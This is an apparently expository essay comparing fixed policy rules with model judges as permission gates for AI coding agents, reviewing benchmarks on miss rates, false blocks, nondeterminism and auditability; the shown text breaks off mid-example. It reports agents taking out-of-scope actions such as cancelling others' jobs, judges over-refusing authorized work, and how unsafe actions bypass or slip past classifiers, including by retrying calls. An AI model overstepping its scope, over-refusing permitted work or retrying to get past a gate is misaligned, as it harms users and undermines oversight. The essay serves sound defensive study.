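Human inspection is a benefit mainly of rules compiled in advance. Nobody will review a policy that a model writes for a single task and the software then discards, and Tiffany and colleagues present the absence of human review as one of Sapien's advantages. Skipping review is convenient, but it means the case for per-task policies has to rest on how often the model gets the policy right, rather than on people's ability to inspect the rules.

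A model's answer is safest where it can only make a verdict stricter, as with Sapien's embedded questions. On Mara's cluster, the administrators could keep the ownership rule and also require that a model find it clear which job she means. If the model wrongly found this unclear, she would have to answer one unnecessary question, and if it wrongly found it clear, she would be no worse off than under the ownership rule alone.

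## Which makes fewer wrong authorization decisions

The miss rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report come from tests of their own products. Researchers outside those companies have tested similar decisions, and several found far more errors. Part of the difference comes from who decided the right answers. A gate that lets an agent cancel a colleague's stale job makes an error in a team where people may cancel only their own jobs, but not in a team where anyone may cancel stale ones. These studies measure errors against standards as different as a vote among phone users and an access list written before the test.

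None of the studies tests a carefully written policy and a model judge on the same requests, which would be the ideal comparison. Most of the evidence is about what fixed rules and model judges each get wrong, and why.

### Agreement with phone users

When a phone app asks to use the camera or the contact list, the right answer is mostly whatever the phone's owner wants. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, a study from ETH Zurich and Huawei, collected 14,682 such decisions from 307 people in the United States and Britain. They covered 111 requests by well-known apps. Six language models then decided the same requests and agreed with the majority on 75 to 86 percent of them. (The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5, and newer ones have since replaced all six.)

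People often differ from the majority, however, and GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 matched individuals' own decisions only about 67 percent of the time. That is a modest score, since a fixed rule that denied every request would have matched 56 percent of the time, because people denied that share of requests. Such a rule would still be impractical, since it would refuse the camera to someone trying to take a picture.

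Groschupp and colleagues set the right answer themselves for twelve of the requests. Six were necessary, because the app needed the permission for something the user had just asked it to do. The other six were unnecessary, because the permission didn't benefit the user or was unrelated to the app's purpose or current activity. Every model allowed the six necessary requests. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also denied all six unnecessary ones, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 denied only three. A majority of the people denied four. Twelve requests are too few to rank the models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 seem to have been at least as careful as a typical user.

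After making their own choices, people saw some of the decisions that GPT-4o had made for them, with its reasons. In 611 cases, the person and the model had disagreed about whether to allow or deny something. People preferred the model's choice in 49 percent of these cases, kept their own in 42 percent, and weren't sure in the rest. They preferred the model's choice in 60 percent of the cases where they had allowed something and it had denied it, but in only 27 percent of the cases where they had denied something and it had allowed it. Since they had just read the model's reasons, the wording may have persuaded some of them even where the model's choice was no better. Still, people changed their minds so often that their first answers are a poor standard for judging a gate.

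For these decisions, GPT-4o also had a short statement of each person's preferences. Such statements raised agreement with the person's own decisions only slightly, from 66.5 to 70.4 percent for GPT-4o and from 67.4 to 69.9 percent for Mistral Medium 3. Agreement fell for some people, by as much as 33 points, and several of them had made choices that contradicted their statements. The statements also made Mistral less safe. On the six unnecessary requests, it allowed something the person had refused in 8.8 percent of decisions, up from 4.4 percent without the statements.

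An operator can avoid wrong permissions by accepting an "allow" only when the model gives it a probability of 100 percent. With that setting, GPT-4o never allowed anything the person had refused. It decided 64 percent of the requests and left the rest to the person, but in 30 percent of those decisions it denied something the person had allowed.

The study excluded apps that try to mislead the model. An AI agent may read deceptive content, so these figures probably overstate how accurately models would authorize an agent's actions.

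### Requests that leave out their limits

A policy can often determine in advance whether an agent's action is authorized. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides such a policy for the benchmark AmPermBench. The benchmark's 128 requests are for an agent to cancel stale jobs, restart unhealthy services, delete old stored files or remove old code branches, and they deliberately vary in ambiguity. The clearest name a single job. Others mention "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the broadest refer to "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, without saying whose.

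Under the policy, the agent may act only on things that match the ticket, belong to the user and are in the environment the user named. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, checked each action against this policy and labeled it. A person reviewed 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

The test covers Claude Code's auto mode as it stood in April 2026, running with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since changed both the model and the product. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

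| | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 81.0% (115 of 142) | 19.8% (22 of 111) |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% (64 of 91) | 31.9% (22 of 69) |

Many of the misses, 51 of the 115, never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some kinds of action without consulting it.

The result in the second row is worse for model judges. The classifier blocked 30 percent of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 32 percent of the safe ones, so a block did not indicate that an action was unsafe. The agent retried some blocked commands one at a time, which inflates the figure for safe actions. When the stakes were higher, auto mode mostly blocked more actions of both kinds. In high-risk environments, such as a production system, it blocked 35 percent of safe actions, compared with 9 percent in low-risk ones, and missed 75 percent of unsafe actions,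 compared with 88 percent.

Auto mode did somewhat better on requests to cancel jobs, the closest match to Mara's request, missing 17 of 32 unsafe actions and blocking 6 of 57 safe ones. Across all four kinds of request, it made little difference. The agent safely completed 32.8 percent of the tasks with auto mode on and 29.7 percent with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues point out that this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The benchmark is also harsh because it relies on a restriction that was in its answer key but not available to the classifier. When a user asks an agent to cancel "the stale jobs", nothing in the request limits it to the user's own jobs, but the answer key does.

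### The same actions with the limits stated

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured how much such missing limits matter. They ran the 128 requests on the November 2026 versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, each with its own model judge, and used the benchmark's answer key to label the actions. They also had Codex's judge review changes inside the sandbox, which it doesn't do by default. The judges missed 54 percent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93 percent in Codex and 80 percent in Qwen Code.

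Of these 143 actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output, so even a perfect reader of the conversation could not have known about it.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the missing limits. For example, one permitted deleting only files in the development environment that were owned by "alex" and belonged to the "auth" component. They sent the recorded actions back to the same judges, without running them:

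| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs slightly from the original runs because the judges evaluated the same actions again and sometimes reached a different verdict. Both error rates fell, as one would expect if the judges had lacked a relevant fact.

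Using a stronger model did not make up for the lack of that fact. With the original requests, a stronger OpenAI model in Codex missed 82 of 84 actions, compared with 77 for the default, and a stronger Qwen model missed 26 of 35, compared with 25. In Claude Code, replacing the judge with Claude Opus 5.5 cut the misses from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the same change raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

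A judge that has the rule may still lack the information to tell whether it applies. For example, a command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show who owns the job. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions. Even with the limits stated, the models missed 60 percent of the out-of-scope job cancellations. They missed only 4 percent when they could also read the output of the agent's earlier commands, which listed the owners. Claude Code's classifier doesn't read such output, for the reasons Anthropic gives, and this is a drawback of that design.

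Codex's remaining errors had a different cause. Its judge rates how well the user's request authorizes an action and how risky the action is, then approves or blocks it. In one run with the limits stated, it rated authorization as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. A line of code that denies any action with a low authorization rating would have blocked all 16. This supports designs in which a model answers questions and a rule decides.

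When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the limits stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. For Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 percent.

These are best-case figures because the added sentences came from the answer key and were complete, whereas real users would leave things out. Anyone who can write such a sentence can also write it as a fixed rule, since it refers only to an environment, an owner and a component.

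Limits written in prose can also be too short to help. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models that score an action against 23 rules, with ordinary code combining the scores into a decision. With one-sentence rules, a model called Jev detected 89.3 percent of hazards but interrupted 30.6 percent of harmless actions. After Beno added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, Jev detected 98.2 percent and interrupted 4.8 percent. This evidence is less independent than the rest because Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells such a gate, and two language models supplied the labels.

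Jev raised a false alarm on only 2.5 percent of individual checks, but each action had to pass 23 checks, so the false alarms added up to a high rate of interruptions.

### Requests that differ only in who has authority

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, document and tool, and differ only in one fact about authority, so that the model should act in one and refuse in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero.

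For example, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete the tasks in it, one of which is to send a client's contact list to a colleague. In one version of the pair, a label above the memo names a verified colleague as its author. In the other, it names an outsider whose identity the system couldn't confirm. The remaining pairs vary what the user's session permits. In some of those, the request comes directly from the user, and in others it comes from a verified colleague's document. Access lists and source labels determined the right answers before the test, so scoring didn't require a judge's interpretation.

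Siu and colleagues tested ten models that were current in spring 2026 on 135 pairs:

| What the model receives | Both halves right |
|---|---|
| No information about authority | 5.8% |
| The author of each document and the session's permissions | 49% |
| The same, plus a perfect check that blocks every unauthorized call | 63% |

The first figure is no better than chance, because the model can't distinguish the two halves without the information. Siu and colleagues examined four open-source systems for running agents and found that none gives the model information about the user's permissions.

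With the information, models refused 86 percent of unauthorized requests, compared with 40 percent without it. But they also failed to carry out 37 percent of authorized requests, and this figure hardly changed whatever information they received. In an audit of 500 of these failures, 22 percent were refusals because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, even though the user had permission to use it. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98 percent of unauthorized requests but completed only 33 to 61 percent of authorized ones, while Grok 4.20 completed 79 percent of authorized requests but refused only 32 percent of unauthorized ones.

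The last row of the table is this benchmark's closest test of a fixed rule. For two-thirds of the pairs, the perfect check is a lookup in a list of permissions, which a policy engine performs without error if the list is correct. For the pairs that depend on a document's author, the check also requires a record of which document led the agent to make the call, which most systems don't keep. No gate can raise the score above 63 percent, because a gate can't carry out an authorized action that the agent never attempts.

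SudoBench tests only the model that performs the task. A separate judge with no task of its own might be less reluctant about sensitive material, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

### Two Makefiles

Even complete information about the request and the user's authority may not be enough, because the text of a command doesn't always reveal what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give an example in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a very common command. What it deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile:

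```
command in both projects:    make clean && make

project A    "clean" deletes the source code and its history
project B    "clean" deletes only the build folder
```

A gate that sees only the command must allow it in both projects or block it in both, even if the gate uses a highly capable model instead of a fixed rule. The gate could read the Makefile first, but the Makefile may start other programs whose effects are just as uncertain.

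The paper's system, CAPER, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, switches the network off, runs the command and records which files changed and what connections it attempted. A model judge reads a short report of these effects along with the user's request. If the judge allows the command, the changes stay. If it blocks the command, the software restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

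Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six existing systems on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of development work in which the obvious way to proceed can cause harm. Rule checks and a model judge together determined whether harm had occurred. It occurred in 6.7 percent of tasks with CAPER, 14.8 to 21.2 percent with the other six systems, and 19.7 percent with no approval step, so some of the existing systems reduced harm little or not at all.

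The six include a checker called CARE, which applies fixed rules to the command and passes unclear cases to a model. Its harm rate was 15.0 percent, nearly the same as the 14.8 percent for Claude Code's auto mode. This is the closest these studies come to directly comparing rules with a model.

A second benchmark pairs each dangerous task with a harmless twin that has the same request and command. CAPER's judge blocked the command in 61.8 percent of the harmless twins without a report of its observed effects, and in 1.0 percent with the report. The rate of harm on the dangerous tasks also fell with the report, from 17.6 to 7.8 percent. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm also fell, but the judge still blocked 61.8 percent of the twins.

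On SABER, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with CAPER (48.6 percent) than without any approval step (57.4 percent), because it more often declined or stopped to ask. The method also works only for effects that software can undo. It could show that a command deletes the wrong folder, but if Mara's agent cancels a job on a real cluster, restoring a snapshot of her files won't bring the job back.

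### What fixed limits block by mistake

Fixed rules make mistakes too, as the audit of the airline gates found, but most of these studies don't count those mistakes. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), from the company Accomplish AI, offers a broader measure. It studied the kind of restrictions that businesses impose on all their software by running twelve coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy allowed connections only to a fixed list of sites, allowed writing only to a small part of the file system, and denied administrator privileges.

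Every agent's task success rate was lower under the policy, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points. The benchmark's own tests measured success, and two of them rejected some valid solutions, so the true losses are slightly smaller.

For seven of the tasks, no solution could comply with the policy. An agent that had always solved all seven before would lose about eight points on them. The agents that lost 18 points must therefore have lost at least ten on tasks that were still possible, mostly because they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

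Davidovich and colleagues didn't measure how much harm the policy prevented, so their result shows only the drawbacks of strict rules. An administrator could also relax the rules where they were too restrictive.

### When dangerous actions are rare

Error rates per action can be misleading about how a gate performs in daily use. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 20 (a made-up figure) are dangerous. Suppose also that the gate misses 17 percent of the dangerous actions and blocks 0.4 percent of the safe ones, the rates Anthropic reported for auto mode in March 2026.

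```
dangerous actions        20
    allowed  (17%)              3.4
    blocked  (83%)             16.6

harmless actions      9,980
    blocked  (0.4%)            39.9

share of blocks that are correct  =  16.6 / (16.6 + 39.9)  =  29%
```

About three dangerous actions get through, and only about 29 percent of the 56 or 57 blocks are correct. The gate wrongly stops just one harmless action in 250, but harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 499 to one, so there are more wrong blocks than correct ones.

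If 200 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, 81 percent of the same gate's blocks would be correct, but about 34 dangerous actions would get through. A company can't calculate either number from the published error rates unless it knows how often its own agents propose dangerous actions.

The same arithmetic applies to a fixed rule. A rule against force-pushing might catch every force-push, but if the company's developers usually have a good reason to force-push, most of the rule's blocks will be wrong. A rule makes few wrong blocks when the company wants to stop nearly every action it matches. Ownership rules on a cluster meet this condition because people rarely have a good reason to cancel a stranger's job.

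### Judgment, missing information and missing checks

In AmPermBench, 51 of the 142 unsafe actions (36%) never reached the classifier, so neither a better model nor a policy engine in the same place would have caught them. This is a failure of what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. The share of unsafe actions that bypass the check probably varies a lot between products and kinds of work.

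For actions that a model does review, the test in which Yang and colleagues gave nine models common instructions is the best guide to what goes wrong. All of these figures are for the same 143 out-of-scope actions:

| What the models could read | Missed |
|---|---|
| The request and the agent's tool calls | 58% |
| The same, plus tool outputs and the current facts about each target | 59% |
| The request with its limits stated, and the tool calls | 9% |
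| The same, plus tool outputs | 2% |
| The same, plus the current facts about each target | 1% |

Nearly all the misses in this test came from missing information, and very few came from bad judgment when the models had the information they needed. Knowing who owned a job didn't help the models until they also knew that the decision depended on ownership.

This division holds only for limits that software can check exactly, such as AmPermBench's limits on owners, environments and components. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the original requests and their added sentences together gave the right label for all 389 combinations of request and target they observed. A policy engine with the same facts would therefore have made no errors. When given the limits but no tool outputs, the models still wrongly blocked 9 percent of the authorized actions. Where an organization can write down its limits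 and record the facts they depend on, fixed rules make fewer wrong decisions.

Misjudgment causes more of the errors when the limit depends on what somebody meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had the user's words but inferred too much consent from them. The models in SudoBench were given the session's permissions and still failed to carry out more than a third of the authorized requests. These studies report no error rate for fixed rules on questions of consent, because nobody has written rules that could answer them.

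## Whether the same request gets the same answer

Windley and Fatmi both want authorization to be consistent, and a policy engine meets that requirement. People use "consistent" for three different properties, and whether a model judge can match a policy engine depends on which one they mean.

The narrowest kind of consistency is reproducibility, which means that the judge gives the same verdict when it decides the same request again. A judge can also be stable under rewording, so that a user gets the same verdict for "cancel my job" and "kill my job", and stable across updates, so that verdicts stay the same when the provider replaces the model with a newer version. A reproducible judge can still change its verdict when a request is reworded or the model is updated.

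### Why temperature zero is not enough

The best-known cause of variation is sampling, in which the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but the output often still varies because the probabilities change slightly from run to run.

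They vary because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Imagine a machine that keeps only three significant digits:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000 + 4  =  1000      (1004 rounds to 1000)
1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010      (1008 rounds to 1010)
```

The chips that run language models split long sums into pieces, add the pieces in parallel and combine the results. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits the sums. The same request can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

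Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main cause in September 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quotes the lab's explanation that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by the software vendor Morph, reports that 1,000 identical runs in the lab's demonstration produced 80 different outputs. The lab then rewrote the low-level routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all the runs matched.

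The changes in probability are tiny, and they affect the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. If a judge answers with a single token, its answer can change only on requests where "allow" and "deny" are about equally likely. If it reasons in prose first, there may be a near tie at any of several hundred tokens, and one different word early on can change the verdict.

Prefix caching is another cause. If a prompt starts with text the server has already processed, the server can reuse the stored results. This suits model judges, whose prompts all begin with the same instructions and policy. But the stored results come from slightly different arithmetic than a fresh computation would use.

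*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of caching by sending requests one at a time, so that batches can't vary, and at temperature zero. In each of its 80 tasks, an agent calls tools over several steps. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and probability. With caching on, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, produced a different result from the uncached run in 37.4 percent of tasks. This rose to 82.5 percent when the model's weights were compressed to a four-bit format, which many people use to fit a model on cheaper hardware. Running the compressed model twice with the server's default settings gave different results in 20.0 to 28.7 percent of tasks, depending on task order.

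The test counted a difference if even one token changed anywhere in about ten requests, so these figures would be much lower for a one-word verdict. In a separate test on school mathematics, caching changed which problems the model got right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. A gate with the same behavior would keep its miss rate but not always miss the same actions.

### Deterministic modes and their cost

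As of late 2026, operators who run their own models can turn off most of this variation. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, both have a deterministic mode that is off by default. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the mode as a beta feature but lists dozens of tested models, including large ones such as DeepSeek-V3. The mode in vLLM at first worked on only two recent series of Nvidia chips, but it now works on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips.

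Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried the first version of vLLM's batch-invariant mode on their own machines, and none of the small models they tested was batch invariant. They didn't test the model for which the developers had claimed success, so that claim may still have been true. An operator who depends on the mode should test it on the model and chips they will use.

SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, which also makes random sampling repeatable. The mode computes the random draws from a number called the seed, so the same request with the same seed gets the same output even at a temperature above zero. The documentation lists prefix caching as compatible with most, but not all, supported setups.

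LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in normal mode, a single prompt in batches of varying size produced three or four different outputs over 50 trials. Prompts cut from one long text produced up to 18. In deterministic mode, every test produced only one distinct output.

Deterministic inference is slower. LMSYS reports a slowdown of 61.5 percent with Thinking Machines' original routines and an average of 34.35 percent with SGLang's, and recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, but the server had to run the whole batch through the slower routines, and throughput fell by 56 percent. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74 percent with batch-invariant routines and proposes a faster method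 based on scheduling and padding the batches. A team running a small judge on its own server could probably accept a slowdown of a third, but a company serving thousands of customers from shared machines has little reason to.

Customers of a hosted model usually don't have that choice. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, points out that setting a seed usually can't remove variation that comes from a managed service's batches, routines or model version. Many of the judges that companies use are hosted models, so it matters how much their verdicts vary.

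### How often verdicts change

Ma and colleagues, who designed MetaPermit, sent each of 50 tool-call authorization queries 20 times to MiniMax-M2.7. When the model decided the verdict itself, it gave the same one all 20 times for 16 queries (32 percent). When fixed rules derived the verdict from the model's answers to five questions, the verdict was the same all 20 times for 21 queries (42 percent).

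The answers themselves were much less consistent, and all five answers stayed the same for only three queries. For another 18, the answers varied but the rules still produced the same verdict each time. For example, a call whose arguments don't match the request is denied whether the model rates the risk as high or low. Fixed rules can keep a verdict stable in this way, but verdicts still changed for 29 of the 50 queries. The rules gave stable verdicts for only five more queries than the direct judge did, a difference that could be due to chance.

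Requiring all twenty verdicts to match is a strict test, and the verdicts look more consistent on a milder measure from the same experiment. On average, 87 percent of the direct judge's verdicts on a query matched its most common verdict on that query, compared with 90 percent for MetaPermit. Ma and colleagues left the temperature at the hosting service's default, so some of the variation probably came from random sampling that an operator could have turned off.

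Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, found far more consistent decisions with a similar division of labor. Their system reviews confidentiality agreements for compliance with a company's guidelines and does not make authorization decisions. A model answers narrow true-or-false questions about a contract, and logical rules turn the answers into a decision. With GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, at temperature zero, 97.0 percent of 475 decisions were identical in all ten runs.

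GPT-4.1 also made decisions directly from the guideline and the contract, using four styles of prompt. These decisions were right 73.5 to 76.1 percent of the time in a single run, but the share that was right in all ten runs was 6.8 to 8.9 points lower. For PolicyGuard, the drop was 1.3 points, from 93.4 to 92.1 percent. The unstable decisions clustered around ambiguous guidelines. Six guidelines gave unstable results in all five contracts with at least one style of prompt, which suggests that rewriting a vague policy could improve reproducibility as much as changing the software.

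A model can also label documents in advance, leaving a fixed rule to decide each request. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) had models label 105 synthetic documents, mostly from a medical clinic, with the roles that may read them. A fixed gate then applied the labels to every pairing of a document with one of 24 requesters, 2,520 in all. When a model labeled the same documents five times from identical prompts, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the model. An organization that labels its documents once would enforce whichever labels that run produced.

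The three OpenAI models in that study, which ran at temperature zero where the service allowed it, changed 13 to 40 decisions. The Anthropic models, which ran at default settings, changed 96 to 124. The settings probably explain part of the gap, but the Anthropic models also reasoned before answering in most configurations, so the study can't separate the causes. (Newer models have since replaced all six.)

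The most consistent results come from decision models such as Jev, which return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, sent 50 requests twice to each of five such models, asking which of two responses to a user was better. Four models made the same choice both times for every request, and the fifth did so for 96 percent of requests. The probabilities varied more. One model returned identical probabilities both times for every request, but another never did, and its probabilities changed by as much as 0.11. A gate that blocks every action scoring above 0.2 could therefore block a request that scores near 0.2 one time and allow it the next, even though the model's preferred answer stays the same.

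These studies repeated their requests different numbers of times, which considerably affects the results. The last column of the table shows the result each test would have produced for an imaginary judge that gives its usual verdict 95 percent of the time on every request.

| Study | Runs per request | Same verdict in every run | Imaginary 95% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian, decision models | 2 | 96–100% | 90.5% |
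| Thornton and colleagues, model-written labels | 5 | 95.1–99.5% | 77.4% |
| Malik and colleagues, PolicyGuard | 10 | 97.0% | 59.9% |
| Ma and colleagues, MetaPermit's rules | 20 | 42% | 35.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, direct judge | 20 | 32% | 35.8% |

The same imaginary judge that looks steady after two runs looks erratic after twenty. But the number of runs can't explain the whole difference, since PolicyGuard reached 97 percent where the imaginary judge would reach 60. Temperature probably accounts for some of the rest. The amount of text a model writes before answering probably matters too, since a decision model writes none and MiniMax-M2.7 writes a reasoning trace.

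The share of decisions that change between runs also depends on the mix of cases. In the clinic study, the human-written policy denied nine in ten of the 2,520 combinations. Many of these denials were obvious, such as those for requests from someone whose role belongs to a different part of the organization. Decisions on such clear cases rarely change, so including them lowers the overall percentage. One model, Haiku 4.5, produced the same list of permitted roles in all five runs for only 26 percent of the documents, yet only 4.9 percent of the access decisions changed. An operator who wants to know how consistent a model will be should test it repeatedly on their own doubtful requests.

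### Replaying a log of fifty decisions

Suppose an auditor checks a log of 50 decisions by having the judge decide each request again. Each decision has a 0.97 chance of coming out the same way, independently of the others.

```
chance that all 50 match     =  0.97^50    =  about 22%
expected number of changes   =  50 × 0.03  =  1.5
```

Nearly four in five such replays would show at least one discrepancy, even though the log is accurate and nothing has gone wrong. Each decision would have to repeat 99.9 percent of the time for a replay to have a 95 percent chance of matching the log exactly.

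Real decisions don't all have the same chance of changing. If 47 of the 50 were certain to repeat and the other three each had a 50% chance of changing, the expected number of changes would still be 1.5, but the chance of a perfect match would fall to one in eight. But the auditor would have only three cases to look into, and the judge's scores, if logged, could help identify them.

When the decisions come from a policy engine, a mismatch means that somebody altered the log, that the auditor loaded the wrong version of the policy or the facts, or that the software has a bug. With a model judge, a mismatch may just be noise, so the auditor would have to run the request many times and check whether the judge ever gives the logged verdict.

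But replaying a policy engine's decision works only if somebody has kept its inputs. Suppose the engine let Mara's agent cancel job 4127 last week, and the cluster has since deleted the job's record. The engine now has no owner to check against the ownership rule, so it refuses the same request. An auditor therefore needs the facts as they stood when the engine decided, which are the *S* in Fatmi's condition.

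Model judges are not fundamentally different in this respect. In the caching experiments, the output repeated exactly once the researchers restored the server's cache to its earlier state. Hydari and Iqbal likewise describe a model's output as a fixed function of its inputs, provided that those include everything that affects the calculation. What differs is the length of the list:

```
policy engine:  the request, the policy, the stored facts

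model judge:    the full prompt, the model's weights,
                the temperature and seed,
                the serving software and the chip,
                and, outside a deterministic mode,
                the batch and the cached prefixes
```

A team that runs its own judge can record or control all of these, but a customer of a hosted service can't.

Saving verdicts provides part of the same benefit with less overhead. MetaPermit stores the model's answers and reuses them for identical queries, which also prevents an agent from getting a fresh decision by repeating a call. Without saved answers, if a judge allows a doubtful call one time in ten, an agent that tries three times has a 27 percent chance of getting it through. But saved answers don't help if anything in the query has changed, and in a long session the earlier tool results in the prompt change constantly.

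### Consistent mistakes

A reproducible gate repeats its wrong verdicts, as the airline's baggage gate did. Models repeat many of their mistakes too. In all five runs of the clinic study, GPT-5.4's labels led the gate to release the same nine records that the policy required it to withhold. Another 40 decisions changed between runs, but none involved a record that should have been withheld. GPT-5.4-nano was the steadiest model, with 13 changes, but nine of these involved records that should have been withheld, so the gate released those records in some runs and not in others. Thornton and colleagues conclude that "stability and safety are separate properties".

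PolicyGuard's results give a rough estimate of how many errors full reproducibility would remove. Its decisions were identical in all ten runs for 97.0 percent of cases and correct in all ten for 92.1 percent. The difference, 4.9 percent or about 23 of the 475 decisions, must have been wrong every time. Its error rate in a single run was 6.6 percent, so about three-quarters of its errors were in cases it always got wrong. The rest were in cases where its decision varied between runs, and a deterministic mode would make each of those either always wrong or always right.

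Running the model several times and taking the majority decision has the same limit. In the clinic study, a majority vote over the five runs of Opus 4.8 wrongly released 33 records, one fewer than its best single run. For Sonnet 5, the majority vote wrongly released 66, more than any of its five runs.

Fixed rules are deterministic, which makes their mistakes easier to correct but doesn't show that they make better decisions. Someone who finds a faulty rule can reproduce the error on demand, change a line and confirm that the error is gone. With a model judge, they may need many runs to confirm that the error is real, and more to confirm that a new prompt has fixed it.

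### The next, slightly different request

In Subramanian's repeated test, a decision model called pplx-decider returned exactly the same probabilities for every one of its 50 pairs of requests. But the order of two responses can change which one a model chooses, even though the order has no bearing on which is better. When it was reversed, each of the study's five strongest models, including pplx-decider, changed its choice in 7.7 to 12.9 percent of cases. Kev-4B, a smaller model, did so in 38.6 percent.

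A gate doesn't usually compare two responses, so these percentages don't estimate how often an authorization verdict would change. But they show that a model can be perfectly reproducible and still change its answer when a request is reworded. A deterministic mode fixes the order of the additions but doesn't affect whether the model treats "kill my job" and "cancel my job" alike.

Fixed rules are also sensitive to small changes, as when the `git push` pattern misses another form of the same command. But a rule is predictable, because anyone can read it and work out which changes will alter the verdict. With a model judge, the only way to find out is to test the changes, and there are too many to test them all.

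An update to the model can change verdicts on any request at once. None of these studies followed a judge through a provider's update, but several ran different models on the same prompts, which suggests what a replacement could do. With GPT-5.4's labels, the clinic's gate wrongly released nine records and wrongly refused 100 requests in the first run, while with Sonnet 5's labels it wrongly released 64 and wrongly refused 34. Both kinds of error also changed sharply when Yang, Zhou and colleagues replaced the judge in Claude Code. An update within one family of models might or might not cause smaller changes.

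Operators can reduce this risk by requesting a specific version of a hosted model for as long as the provider offers it, or by running an open model whose weights change only when the operator replaces them. Policy engines get updates too, but their developers can state exactly which verdict each rule should produce and test the new version against that.

### What audits, tests and fair treatment require

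An auditor who only wants to know what the system decided needs an accurate log, which either kind of gate can provide. An auditor who wants to verify that the logged verdict followed from the logged inputs must also be able to reproduce the decision. For this check, it doesn't matter whether the gate would answer a reworded request the same way, because the auditor replays the original words. Model updates matter only if the old version is no longer available, because then nobody can replay the decision.

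Testing depends on reproducibility, stability under rewording, and stability across model updates. Without reproducibility, tests can only estimate how often the gate fails, and even 100 correct verdicts in 100 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. Stability under rewording matters more in use, because users rarely send the exact requests in a test suite. A deterministic judge could pass the same suite every night and still fail on an ordinary request worded differently. A provider's update makes the old results out of date, so the operator has to rerun the tests.

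Treating users fairly mostly means giving them the same answer however they word the same request. If Mara and Deniz each have one running job and ask to cancel it, they should get the same answer even if one writes a full sentence and the other writes three misspelled words. The ownership rule meets this requirement because it never receives their messages. Checking whether a model judge meets it would require testing the model with pairs of requests that state the same facts in different words. SudoBench does the reverse, keeping the request the same and changing a fact about authority.

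Reproducibility matters for fairness too, because two people with equal claims shouldn't get different answers depending on how busy the server was. They can also get different answers if one asks before a model update and the other after. A change to a written policy has the same effect, but the administrators who made it know the date and can tell people what changed.

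## Whether the reason given is the real reason

An auditor can replay a decision to check that the verdict followed from its inputs, but a person whose request fails usually wants to know why. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reports what produced the decision. Policy engines and model judges can both attach a reason to a refusal, but they generate that reason differently.

Suppose Mara's agent tries to cancel job 4140, which belongs to Deniz. A policy engine could log the tests it ran, and a model judge could write a rationale (the wording here is made up):

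```
policy engine
  verdict:                       deny
  is mara the owner?             no   (owner: deniz)
  is mara root?                  no
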